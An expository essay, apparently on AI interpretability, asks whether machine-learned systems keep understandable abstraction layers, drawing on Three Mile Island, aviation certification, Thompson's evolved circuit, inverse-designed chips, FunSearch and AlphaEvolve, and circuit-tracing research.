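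Better instruments alone might not have been enough. The President's Commission also found the operators' training deficient. Derivan defends them on similar grounds in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. He had unusual reason to sympathise, because he was the shift supervisor at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977, when an accident began there in almost exactly the same way, with a relief valve stuck open. His crew found the problem within half an hour, and the reactor was running at low power, so it came to no harm.

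A sensor on the valve itself would have given better information, though a sensor can stick too. An operator who knows that water entering the system must either stay or leave can check any single instrument against the others. The layer that mattered for this check was the balance of water in the reactor, three levels above the physical form of the valve.

### A test by task

These cases suggest a test for which layers of a system matter. An operator needs to predict how the system will behave in new conditions, locate and correct faults, and tell when to stop it. If the operator can do these things, or can reach someone who can in the time available, the layers that remain unknown do not matter for that job. This test gives different results for the two pump controllers.

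| Task | Controller written by an engineer | Trained controller |
|---|---|---|
| Predict behaviour in new conditions | Apply the formula, and check that the pump can deliver the speed | Find out which conditions the training records covered, and test the rest |
| Locate a fault | Compare the speed with the formula, then check sensor, motor and flow | Check the same equipment; if it is sound, the fault lies somewhere among 4,545 numbers |
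| Correct the fault | Repair the equipment or change a line of code | Repair the equipment, or retrain the network and repeat the tests |
| Know when to stop | Know the safe limits of the tank, and what happens if the pump stops | The same |

The bottom row supports the anonymous reader. A float switch that cuts the power when the tank is too full works equally well with either controller, and its installer doesn't need to know how the controller chooses a speed. According to Rasmussen and Lind, operators facing a disturbance should first judge its consequences for production and safety and decide whether to move the plant to a safer state, as the float switch does. They should then see whether other equipment can take over, and only afterwards look for the cause.

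To stop a machine, an operator still needs to understand the layer above it, meaning what depends on it. Stopping a pump that waters a lawn does little harm, but a reactor needs cooling water even after it shuts down. In Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, people at first understand enough to shut down the automated factories and let experts investigate. Their switch works, but they keep the factories running because a country that stopped alone would fall behind its military rivals, not because they don't understand the machines' insides.

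To correct a trained system, an operator may need to know its training data more than its internal mechanism. Creel recounts how Google researchers generated pictures of the features an image-recognition network used to identify dumbbells, and the pictures included arms. The researchers suspected that few or none of the network's training pictures showed a dumbbell without someone lifting it. It would have been hard to say which artificial neurons to alter, but researchers typically fix such problems by retraining, perhaps with pictures of dumbbells on their own. They can locate and correct a fault like this without knowing how the network recognises anything. But they can't confirm by reading the network that the correction has changed nothing else, so they have to test it again.

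The trained controller's greatest weakness is that its behavior is hard to predict. Some allowance is fair, because engineers can't predict everything about conventional software either. As Creel notes, some computations can't be predicted without carrying them out, and no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever finish. A sensible test would list the conditions an operator has to be ready for, such as a burst main or a heatwave, and compare how predictable the trained system and the one it replaces are in each. A town might reasonably accept a controller it understands less well if the float switch will catch every condition in which the town can't predict the controller's behavior.

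If every town in a region bought the same network, though, each operator might pass the test on their own tank without knowing how the controllers would respond together to a drought.

### What a farmer knows about a cow

Christiano expected people to relate to their machines somewhat as they relate to organisms. Farming shows how much people can do with that kind of understanding. A dairy farmer knows what her cows eat, when they are restless and how much milk they should give. She can separate a sick animal from the herd or call a vet without knowing any biochemistry. Of the four tasks, she does well at stopping and at predicting behaviour in familiar conditions, and she often corrects a fault by replacing the cow.

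Part of the farmer's skill is treating the cow as an animal with aims. Rasmussen (1985), in *The role of hierarchical knowledge representation in decisionmaking and system management*, distinguishes causal systems, such as a pump, from intentional ones, whose behaviour people predict from goals and from what the surroundings allow. The farmer can predict that a hungry cow will go to the trough without tracing its nerve signals. This method depends on having the goal right. People have lived with cattle for thousands of years and have seen them in most situations that arise on a farm, whereas a trained agent that has always headed for red doors might be pursuing doors or red things.

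Operators have a harder time when conditions are new. In the 1980s, British farmers gave their cattle feed containing the rendered remains of other animals, and some of it carried bovine spongiform encephalopathy, or mad cow disease. An infected cow typically appeared healthy for about five years, and farmers could not detect the disease from her milk yield. A great many cattle were already incubating it when vets identified it in 1986. Epidemiologists traced it to the feed, and the government banned the practice in 1988, while scientists were still arguing about what the infectious agent was. The feed supply was the layer that mattered for stopping the spread. Farmers could not have discovered this by watching their own herds, but epidemiologists could discover it without first working out the biochemistry.

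The academics in Christiano's story study machine-written treaties much as academics now study "a complex biological system which they have little hope of understanding". Erden and Faltings (2025) are more optimistic about biology. In *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*, they say that complex organisms are understandable at the appropriate level of abstraction. For example, a vet can think of the heart as a pump without following every molecule in it. They think that today's neural networks offer no such level, and that it would be reasonable to demand one even if nobody could expect to understand a large network in every detail.

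Their paper argues for a new way of building AI systems, so they have a reason to stress the faults of the present one, and they assert rather than demonstrate that organisms are understandable in this way. Flint would not count even a tree as comprehensible. But partial understanding may be enough for the task test, and biology supplies a good deal of it. The comparison with organisms is comforting mainly because the farmer can call on vets, laboratories and more than a century of veterinary science. Next year's cows will also have much the same organs as this year's, whereas a company can replace its trained controller overnight with one whose internal organisation nobody has studied.

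### How aviation divides the knowledge

Aviation regulators already decide who has to know what. For conventional software, they accept a 2011 standard called DO-178C. Developers turn each requirement for an aircraft system into requirements for the software, turn those into more detailed ones and write code to meet them. They keep records linking these steps, so an engineer can trace a requirement to the code that fulfils it, or a piece of code to the reason it is there. Developers also have to account for any code that the tests don't run. The demands are heaviest where a failure could destroy the aircraft.

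Pilots don't see any of these records. They learn from manuals and simulators what the equipment does, how it can fail and when to switch it off.

Engineers can't trace a requirement to specific weights in a neural network the way they can trace one to lines of code, though they can link it to the training data and to tests of the finished network. In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed that developers make up for the missing link with evidence about how they selected and checked the data, how they ran the training and how the network performs across a defined range of operating conditions.

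EASA also distinguished between the explanations that different people need. Developers, certification staff and accident investigators need to examine how the system produced its outputs, and investigators also need recordings from the flight. End users, such as pilots and air traffic controllers, need explanations that are relevant to their current decision, suitably detailed and available in time to act. If a camera system that recognises runways meets fog unlike anything it was approved for, the pilot needs to know within seconds that she should not rely on it, while an investigator can spend months working out why. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first formal regulatory proposal for trustworthy AI, which builds on this work.

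Under such rules a pilot might notice little change, since she never read the old code either. The engineers and investigators would lose more. With conventional software, they can expect the records to explain why a particular line is there. With a trained network, they can find out which data and training produced a weight and test what happens when they change it, but there is no designer's reason for them to look up.

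## Whether optimisation produces layers

A trained network might divide into parts that people can describe simply and accurately, even though nobody designed its structure. Premise 3 of the objection, that systems designed by machine learning will keep layers, depends on how often this happens and under what conditions.

### Flint's argument

Flint expects optimisation to produce layers only rarely. In *Search versus design*, he divides an engineer's work into construction and factorisation. In construction, the engineer combines materials until something works. In factorisation, she divides what she has built into parts with short descriptions, so that she can forget the details of each. Flint observed himself programming for about five hours, noting every ten minutes what he was doing. He spent most of the time on construction, but when the code for checking whether a slow operation had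 finished became complicated, he moved it into its own function. The work didn't feel to him like a search through possible programs, though he admitted that he couldn't see what his mind did unconsciously.

Search, on his account, is construction without factorisation. His argument against expecting layers from it runs as follows:

- Designers build a part and its explanation together, and they pass over designs that would work but that they could not explain.
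- Search keeps whatever scores well, and the score does not depend on whether anyone can explain the result.
- Understandable solutions are a tiny share of all possible solutions.
- Search therefore leaves them behind, even if it happens to start from one.

Flint illustrates the difference with two ways of sorting a list of whole numbers, in a setting where a single wrong answer would cost lives. He could train a neural network, since endless examples are easy to generate and check. But even if the network passed every test, the tests would only have covered lists up to some length and numbers up to some size, and Flint would not stake his life on what it does beyond those limits. Before trusting it, he would go through its operations piece by piece, write rough code for what each piece seemed to do, and then try to show that the whole network sorts correctly.

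A programmer who writes a program has its pieces and their descriptions from the start. For example, a program that keeps swapping neighbouring numbers that are out of order, until no such pair is left, can only stop on a sorted list, however long the list is.

A reader of the essay replied that he would trust the network over a human sorter after several million realistic tests, as long as conditions stayed the same. He added that nobody should build a system where one wrong output would be catastrophic. Flint conceded that his example was unrealistically strict. But he thought that an advanced AI system would need some properties that hold at every step, and that people could not confirm these without looking inside the system.

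The claim about rarity is the weakest part of the argument. Flint points out that someone reading through every valid Python program would find a vast number of tangled ones before reaching one that a software company would accept. That is surely true, but almost all of those programs would also be useless. The relevant question is how common understandable solutions are among the high-scoring ones that a particular search is likely to reach. Flint doesn't estimate this, and it would be hard to do.

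He does discuss a more optimistic researcher, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. She argues that a finite set of data can't single out one best model. Many models will score almost as well as the best, and at least one of them is likely to be readable by people. Her laboratory looks for readable models directly. One of them uses a short list of rules about age, sex and earlier offences to predict whether a person will be arrested within two years.

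Flint accepts much of this and concludes that the real trade-off is between readability and ease of implementation, because readable models take more work to find. Rudin's argument therefore weakens the claim that search must sacrifice understanding to score well, but not the claim that an ordinary search will do so if nobody prevents it. The argument also may not extend to harder tasks. Rudin suggested recognising images with networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of familiar ones, but the early stages of these networks remain opaque.

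### Thompson's evolved circuit

In the 1990s Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex ran an evolutionary search with almost no constraints. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997) describes how he used it to wire a real chip to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The output was supposed to stay steady at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other.

The chip was a field-programmable gate array, which users can rewire by loading new settings into its memory. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of its 64 by 64 cells. Each cell could exchange signals with its four neighbours and compute a simple logical function. The settings for the corner took 1,800 bits, which allowed about 10^542 different circuits.

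Many people thought this task impossible. Engineers would normally time the input with a clock or a few external components, but Thompson supplied neither. Each cell responded in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasted a millisecond, more than 200,000 times as long.

The search began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. For each string, a desktop computer configured the chip, played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and measured the output. The score was proportional to

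|k₁V₁ − k₁₀V₁₀|,

where V₁ and V₁₀ are the output voltage added up over the 1 kHz bursts and the 10 kHz bursts. Thompson set the constants k₁ and k₁₀ so that a circuit that merely passed its input straight to its output would score zero. The best string survived unchanged into the next generation. The computer made the other 49 by combining parents, with better strings more likely to be chosen, and flipping an average of 2.7 bits in each.

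The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts whatever its input. After 220 generations, the best one roughly copied its input. By generation 2,550, it was producing waveforms that, Thompson wrote, "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". The last stray spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100. The run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks, while Thompson worked on something else.

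Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. He traced every connection back from the output, which eliminated about half of them. Next, he had the computer hold cells at constant values, keeping each one fixed if the circuit still worked. This left only 32 cells that the circuit needed. Some cells had no path to the output, yet holding one of them constant badly disrupted the circuit. Thompson suspected that such cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

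Digital designers follow rules that keep each logic gate in the conditions where it behaves as specified. Thompson imposed no such rules, so the evolved circuit used the gates as fast amplifiers and relied on whatever they did when connected in loops. The search produced no layers above the gates, and it also broke the layer that the chip's makers had provided. Someone who knew only what a logic gate is supposed to do would have misunderstood this circuit.

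The circuit also depended on temperature and on its position on the chip. During evolution the chip had stayed between about 26°C and 36°C, and the circuit worked perfectly across that range. When Thompson warmed it to 43°C and cooled it to 23.5°C, the output flickered for one of the two tones at each temperature. When he loaded the circuit into a different corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 percent. Another circuit from the final population scored within 0.1 percent of perfect in the new position, and a further 100 generations restored perfect performance.

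As a remedy, Thompson proposed scoring each candidate circuit on about ten chips at once, held at different temperatures and supply voltages. This would probably have produced a more robust circuit, but only for the kinds of variation someone had thought to include.

This is one small circuit, and Thompson found its lack of modules unsurprising because nothing in his method favoured them. A trained network also can't usually undermine the layer beneath it this way, because training adjusts the numbers in a calculation, and the processor carries out that calculation much as it would any other. The experiment is better evidence for Flint's claim that search doesn't need layers than for how often search goes without them.

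### A partial analysis

Two years later, Thompson and Paul Layzell reported on a much longer attempt to understand the circuit. They wanted to know whether it would keep working, because a circuit with feedback loops can work for a long time and then suddenly change its behaviour. A five-second test would not reveal this.

They began by drawing the working cells as if they were ordinary logic gates, and the circuit divided into three parts. A high input forced the loops in the first two parts into a fixed state within about 20 nanoseconds. The third part was a loop that held the output steady. They also found that the circuit responded to the length of each high pulse in the input. The output settled on the right value within 200 nanoseconds of the end of a pulse.

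Thompson and Layzell could not work out how the circuit measured the pulse. It seemed completely inactive while the pulse lasted. Its power consumption fell to the resting level, and none of the internal signals they could observe changed. A detector they built for extremely short stray pulses found none. Neither a computer simulation nor a copy made from separate chips did the task. They guessed that some unintended part of the chip was slowly gaining or losing charge, but could not confirm it.

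They did explain the unconnected cells, which lay on or beside paths where tiny delays were critical. They could also answer their practical question. A disturbance was very unlikely to build up and cause trouble later, because every high pulse reset the circuit to the same stable state.

Even without knowing how the circuit kept time, an engineer could therefore have had some confidence that it would keep working on its original chip. But she could not have mass-produced it, because it performed worse on another chip of the same type. The analysis found something like layers in a circuit that nobody had designed to have them, though this took specialists, new instruments and repeated experiments for only 32 cells, and the specialists could not explain the central mechanism.

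### Wireless chips with a specified edge

Kaushik Sengupta, an engineering professor at Princeton, leads a group that also uses search to produce strange-looking hardware. In December 2024 he and his colleagues published a method in *Nature Communications* for designing chips that handle very high-frequency radio signals. Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'* reports that the method did in hours what would have taken people weeks, and that the manufactured chips outperformed existing designs. The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs* includes the rest of the sentence quoted in that headline, "but they can work better".

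*Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers*, an earlier paper on the method, explains that engineers usually begin such a design with a familiar arrangement of standard elements and then adjust it. Sengupta's group instead starts from the required behaviour and works backwards to a shape. In *Deep Learning Aided Modelling and Inverse Design for Multi-Port Antennas*, Karahan, Shao and Sengupta divided a surface into small pieces so that the search could produce almost any shape.

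The required behaviour concerns the ports, the points where signals enter or leave the part. Engineers describe it with scattering parameters. If a wave aⱼ enters at port j, nothing enters anywhere else, and a wave bᵢ comes out at port i, then

Sᵢⱼ = bᵢ / aⱼ.

A part with four ports has 16 of these numbers at each frequency. Most of the oddly shaped metal pieces in these designs respond in proportion to the signal they receive. The 16 numbers determine how such a part behaves in any circuit that connects to it only through its ports, whatever its shape. Thompson had no equivalent numbers for his circuit, which was full of amplifiers and feedback, so its response to two tones revealed little about how it would respond to anything else.

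Two papers from June 2026 show in detail how such a search works. Both concern the combiner in a Doherty amplifier, which joins the outputs of two amplifiers so that the device stays efficient below full power. The design area is a grid of 15 by 15 squares, each either metal or empty, which gives about 5 × 10^67 possible layouts. Fully simulating the electromagnetic fields for every candidate would take too long, so the researchers train a neural network to predict the simulation's results.

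*Inverse Design of Compact and Wideband Inverted Doherty Power Amplifiers* (2026) trained a network to predict how a layout will behave, using 5,000 simulated layouts and flipping and rotating them to make the set four times larger. *Deep Learning-Driven Inverse Design of Doherty Power Amplifiers Using Pixelated Combiners* (2026) used about 75,000, enlarged to 600,000. Its network makes each prediction in under a millisecond. An evolutionary algorithm then searches for a layout with the right predicted behaviour. In the first project, the network's predictions for the chosen combiner agreed well with a full simulation, and the researchers built a prototype.

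The wireless chips are fairly similar to the anonymous reader's fractal-like mining robot. Nobody can say why a particular patch of metal is where it is, but an engineer can use the part, test it against its specification and replace it if it fails. She has also lost less understanding than it may seem, because conventional chips of this kind are often too complex for a person to understand fully, according to Live Science.

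The support for premise 3 is limited, however, because people supplied the layer. They decided where the ports would be and what had to happen there, and the search only filled the space between them. They could also check the generated designs against well-understood physics, which mattered because many did not work. Sengupta told Live Science that human designers still had to correct such mistakes.

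Even a complete description of the part's ports doesn't show how its fields affect neighbouring parts. Finding that out requires simulating them together. *A Survey on the Symbiosis of Artificial Intelligence and Terahertz Networks* (2026) notes that this unwanted coupling matters more as frequencies rise. The survey also describes newer work in which a learning algorithm chooses an amplifier's architecture as well as the shapes inside it. People may then specify only the amplifier's outer boundary and leave its internal boundaries to the search.

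USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026) describes a search that uses several of a chip's metal layers, whereas earlier work, including Princeton's, used one. The search needs no neural network or training data, so the difficulty of explaining its results comes from the huge space of shapes it searches rather than from machine learning in particular.

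### Pressures towards modules

Flint allows that natural selection has pushed living things somewhat towards separable parts, perhaps because a genome can store only so much information. Another reader of his essay thought he should have gone further, arguing that biological systems are modular at many scales and that modules help a search by letting it change one part without disturbing the rest.

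Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon tested a version of this idea in *Spontaneous Evolution of Modularity and Network Motifs* (2005). They evolved simulated circuits made of logic gates. One goal was to compute

(x XOR y) AND (z XOR w),

where XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. When they kept this goal fixed, evolution usually found tangled circuits that worked. In other runs they switched the goal back and forth every 20 generations, replacing the AND with an OR. The circuits that evolved under these conditions tended to have one part for each XOR and another that combined the results, so they could adapt to each switch with a few changes. When the goal stopped changing, modular circuits tended to lose their modules again.

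Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson found in *The Evolutionary Origins of Modularity* (2013) that networks can evolve modules even with a fixed goal if the search penalises connections. They evolved small neural networks to recognise patterns on the left and right halves of an eight-pixel artificial retina. When the search rewarded only performance, the networks were mostly not modular. When it also favoured networks with fewer connections, many developed separate parts for the two halves, and performance improved too.

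These experiments show a real gap in Flint's argument. A score can ignore human understanding completely and still favour separable parts. Designers could use this deliberately by varying the goals of a search or charging it for connections. But both experiments used tiny networks on problems that the researchers knew would split neatly into halves, and it is unclear how many valuable tasks do. (Whether large networks trained in the usual way contain modules is something researchers have to find out by examining them.)

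Modules also do not come with explanations. Flint agreed with his reader that evolved systems can be modular, but replied that people need descriptions of the parts too. A third reader observed that designed objects have a similar problem, since Isaac Newton could not have made much sense of a pile of smartphones without manuals or any experience of similar devices.

Building explanation into the score is harder. Flint describes how Wu and colleagues tried to train medical neural networks that a decision tree, a simple chart of yes-or-no questions, could approximate. On one task, the tree agreed with its network on only about 85 to 90 percent of test cases. The training also shaped only the network's answers, so a doctor reading the tree would learn little about how the network reached them, and nothing useful about the cases where the two disagreed.

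### Searching among readable programs

Another way to get understandable results is to search only among things that people can read. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2023, does this with computer programs. A researcher writes most of a program and a way to score it, and leaves one function for the system to improve. A language model proposes new versions of the function, a computer runs and scores them, and the best go back to the model as examples for the next attempt.

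FunSearch made progress on the cap set problem, in which mathematicians look for the largest set of points in a grid with no three in a line. In eight dimensions, it wrote a program that builds a set of 512 points, while the largest previously known set had 496. In related work, the researchers read one of its programs and noticed that it used a symmetry they had not known about. They limited the search to solutions with this symmetry and got a better result. Thompson's colleagues were unlikely to learn a reusable principle from his circuit in this way.

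FunSearch also found rules for packing items into bins as they arrive. The formulas look arbitrary, but the researchers could describe what they do. The rules put an item in a nearly full bin only if it fits very tightly, and otherwise put it where more room will remain, to avoid small gaps that nothing will fill.

AlphaEvolve, a more powerful successor that Google DeepMind announced in 2025, can revise much larger programs. Google reported that one of its scheduling rules recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's worldwide computing resources. The engineers preferred this rule to one from a trained neural network partly because they could read it, debug it and predict what it would do. AlphaEvolve also suggested removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's chips. It wrote the change in the language that chip designers use, so the designers could check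 that the new circuit computed the same results as the old one. Such a change respects the contract of the logic gates, which Thompson's search was free to ignore. Google is describing its own product, but the benefits it reports are the ones that operators need.

Both systems produce more readable programs than Flint's argument might suggest because neither picks at random from all possible programs. The language model learned from code that people wrote for other people to read, so the search starts among readable programs. FunSearch also gives some preference to shorter programs, which tends to keep the search near them.

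Readable code can still produce an answer that nobody can explain. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. For over 50 years, the best general method had needed 49. A patient reader who knows some algebra can check that the new method works, but the list of numbers that defines it does not show why 48 multiplications are enough.

A commenter on Flint's essay asked whether an artefact works because of its explanation or because it passed an evaluation. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve keep programs because they score well, and any explanation in the code is a by-product of how the language model learned to write. Flint hoped instead for a way to automate design, with each part and its explanation built together, but he said nobody yet knew how to do this. Search over programs is still the best evidence here for premise 3, at least for programs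 short enough that someone reads them.

### Learned parts inside larger systems

Most companies that use machine learning put trained models into software that people designed. A model that nobody can divide into layers might still serve as a single layer of that software, like the metal parts in Sengupta's chips, if it has a clear boundary. D. Sculley and colleagues at Google argued in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that learned components often erode the boundaries programmers draw between parts of a program, because their behaviour depends on outside data and developers use machine learning where they can't write down the behaviour they want.

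The paper's best-known principle is "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If a model uses a hundred inputs and the typical values of one of them shift, retraining may change the weight the model gives to all the others. This happens because a trained model mixes all its inputs together, whereas Parnas wanted each decision in a program to affect only one module.

The trouble can also spread from one model to another. A team might build a second model to correct the first one's mistakes because this is quicker than starting again. If somebody later fixes the first model, the second will keep correcting mistakes that are no longer there, and the whole system may get worse. Sculley and colleagues also warned about undeclared consumers, teams that use a model's output without telling its owners. In contract terms, the owners may be able to say how accurate the model has been, but not exactly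 which assumptions that accuracy depends on or who relies on the model.

Sijie Yan and colleagues showed in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2021) that an image classifier with a lower overall error rate than its predecessor can still misclassify pictures that the older one got right. They called these errors negative flips, and reduced them by training the new model to agree with the old one where the old one was correct. A user who looks only at the overall error rate will miss these new errors, even if they fall on the cases she cares about most.

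In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared how the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, solved a set of programming problems. The share of answers that would run exactly as delivered fell from 52 percent to 10 percent, mainly because the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code. With the marks removed, its code did at least as well as the March version's.

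A programmer could fix this with a line or two of code, and developers can let customers keep using the same version of a model for a time. But a program that ran GPT-4's answers directly would have stopped working after an update that made the model no worse at programming, because the program relied on behaviour that OpenAI had never promised to preserve.

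## Whether layers can be found inside trained networks

Researchers who look for layers inside a trained network need a way to tell whether an explanation of how it works is true or only sounds right.

The stages of calculation that developers call a network's layers are a poor guide to abstraction layers. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, each stage reads from a shared list of numbers and adds its results to it. Any later stage can use anything an earlier one added, so the boundaries between stages don't hide information, which was the purpose of Parnas's boundaries between modules.

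The mechanisms researchers find can also span many stages. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) traced how a small language model built at OpenAI closes a quotation mark in computer code. The mechanism used one stage at the very start of the network and another ten layers later.

### Testing an account by changing the network

In causal abstraction, a simple model describes a network if intervening on matching parts of both gives matching results. For example, someone might claim that a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, by first adding a and b. The network's answers alone can't confirm this, because a network that first added b and c would give the same ones. But a researcher can change the part that supposedly holds the sum of a and b, and check whether the answer changes as it should if the claim is true.

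Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Here L is the network, H is the simple model, and i is a change someone makes to the network. Run means computing all the resulting values. The rule ω gives the matching change to the model, and τ translates the network's values into the model's. The equation must hold for every change to the network that has a counterpart in the model.

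In the adding example, the simple model H computes one intermediate value, S = a + b, and then outputs S + c. The network has two middle neurons, p = a + b and q = c, and outputs p + q. The translation τ maps p to S.

- With inputs 1, 2 and 3, p is 3 and the output is 6.
- With inputs 10, 20 and 30, p is 30 and the output is 60.
- With inputs 1, 2 and 3 again, but with p set to 30 from the second run, the output is 33.

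The simple model also gives 33 when S is 30 and c is 3, so it passes. Someone who thought p held b + c would have predicted 51, because they would have taken 20 + 30 from the second run and added the original 1.

Training rarely produces such a tidy network. Suppose that the middle neurons instead compute

p = 2(a + b) + 3c and q = (a + b) + 2c,

and that the output is p − q. The answers are still correct. With inputs 1, 2 and 3, p is 15 and q is 9, and with inputs 10, 20 and 30 they are 150 and 90. If a researcher now copies p alone from the second run into the first, the output is 150 − 9 = 141, which makes no sense under either account. Neither neuron holds the partial sum.

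The two neurons encode S jointly, however, since S = 2p − 3q and c = 2q − p. To set S to 30 and leave c at 3, the researcher has to change both neurons, setting p to 69 and q to 36. The output is then 33, as the model predicts. Geiger and colleagues call this regrouping of the network's values a translation, and they count a network as implementing an algorithm if the algorithm passes the test after a suitable translation.

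In one experiment, researchers trained a network to look at two pairs of objects and judge whether the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm would compare the objects within each pair and then compare the two results. No grouping of individual neurons fitted this algorithm, but the researchers did find a fit after they rotated the axes along which they measured the neurons' activity.

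Causal abstraction makes half of Flint's definition of a layer testable. Researchers can use it to check whether an account is accurate, at least for the changes they try, but people still have to judge whether the account is simple enough to use.

### Separate functions in mixed neurons

Neurologists have long used damage to identify separate parts of the brain. If injury to one region impairs one ability and spares another, and injury to a second region does the reverse, the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms. This pattern is called a double dissociation. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for double dissociations in artificial networks that other researchers had thought lacked modules.

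Their main example was a network of 256 units trained on 11 tasks from psychology and neuroscience. Each unit used the tanh function, which squeezes its value into the range from −1 to 1. In such networks, most units respond during many tasks. The researchers chose a task that requires pointing away from a stimulus and another that requires reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. They looked for one part of the network's activity that served each task, set each part to zero while the network ran, and measured the loss of accuracy. The score is

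smaller intended loss − larger unintended loss,

or zero if this is negative. A score of 1 would be a perfect separation.

The tanh network scored 0.00 when each part had to consist of whole neurons. It scored 0.37 after a rotation of the axes and 0.47 after a general linear map, which can also stretch and skew the axes, like the translation in the second adding network. Its functions were partly separate, although individual neurons mixed them. Networks with a different unit function scored 0.59 even with whole neurons.

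A sufficiently flexible map might create a separation that the network itself lacks. Saha and colleagues tested for this on other networks, trained to report either the motion or the colour of a display. The learned maps scored 0.26 on average. Random maps that stretched the axes just as much scored about 0.001, and maps trained on scrambled answers scored 0.01. The separation therefore seems to come from the networks rather than the maps.

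The scores of 0.37 and 0.47 come from one pair of tasks with nothing in common. When Saha and colleagues tried pairs that share a computation, such as comparing two stimuli at once and comparing them after a delay, no linear map scored above about 0.05. This is the correct result, because both tasks depend on the same computation. But it limits the method's use for finding layers, because a double dissociation can find only the parts that two tasks do not share, and engineers value a part like an adder because thousands of programs share it.

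The method also missed much of what contributed to the networks' accuracy. In the motion and colour networks, removing everything except the two parts it identified lowered accuracy on both tasks from about 87 percent to 72 percent.

For image and language models, the main results come from searching for similar items, not from removing anything. In Swin-Base, an image model, the researchers separated the content of each picture from its artistic style, then found the picture's nearest neighbours in each part. Neighbours in the style part were about 16 times as likely to share the picture's style as neighbours in the content part, and neighbours in the content part were about five times as likely to share its content as neighbours in the style part. With whole neurons, both ratios were close to 1. The researchers found a similar separation between grammar and meaning in language models at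 every stage they examined.

These searches show that a researcher can separate the information, but not that the network uses it separately. For example, in the motion and colour networks, an older method found one direction of activity that predicted motion well and another that predicted colour well, but removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Saha and colleagues describe removal tests on the larger models as a natural next step.

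### Circuits that people can read

Gao and colleagues tried to make networks simpler instead of finding a better way to view them. They trained transformers on Python code and forced almost all the weights to be zero, leaving about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then had only a few connections, which a person might be able to follow.

The team wrote 20 small tasks in which the model had to choose between two ways to continue some code. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of neurons and connections, or circuit, that could do it with everything else held at its average value. If the model could still do the task, the circuit was sufficient. If the model failed when only the circuit was removed, the circuit was also necessary. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks of comparable ability.

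The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. When the string has to end, a later part of the network finds the opening mark and copies its type. Someone could write this procedure as a few lines of code.

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the text so far, then checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list within a list. The researchers predicted that this would fail in a very long list, because the other text would dilute the average. When they tested this, the model left out the second bracket. Ordinary networks of similar ability made the same mistake. A stray opening bracket in an earlier comment could also make the sparse model close a simple list twice.

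This is the best evidence in the section that someone has found a mechanism and not just a plausible story, because the account predicted failures nobody had seen. It also showed the researchers under what conditions the part would stop working, which is what an operator wants to know.

The researchers explained only a small amount of behaviour, though. They chose three circuits because they looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took about a day each. Their account of the third, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, was less complete. Even the bracket circuit had many connections to other parts of the network, and they thought it would be hard to trace without already knowing the task. Some neurons also meant something different outside the tasks.

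*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the approach to single weights. It reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the remaining weights individually, far more than in an ordinary network. But a weight may take part in several circuits and do something different in each, so explaining the weights separately does not explain the network as a whole.

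Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and say they are unlikely ever to match the most advanced models. To partly address this, the team trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the two. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark made the ordinary model more likely to choose the other type. A similar change to a signal for colons had a weaker effect. The researchers call these results preliminary.

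Anthropic's circuit tracing, published in March 2025, works on models that people use. Researchers train a substitute for part of the model, built from features that are each active only occasionally and often have a recognisable meaning. For a given prompt, they then draw a graph of which features influenced which others on the way to the answer.

In one example, the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed a step for Texas between Dallas and Austin. When researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered Sacramento. This is the same kind of test as changing the partial sum in the adding network.

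Anthropic's researchers said the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In tests on a smaller model, the substitute predicted the same next word as the original only about half the time. Gao and colleagues add that the method does not fully explain what determines which earlier words the model attends to, and that such circuits may partly reflect the abstractions researchers chose. Each graph also describes only one prompt, so an operator who knew how the model had handled Dallas would still have to check whether it handled other cities the same way.

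### The same picture from different insides

All these methods assume there is something orderly to find. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that standard training may leave much less order inside a network than its good performance suggests. The paper compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes a pixel's position and gives its colour, so the picture shows everything the network can do. Researchers can also draw each neuron's response as a picture to see how the network forms the skull.

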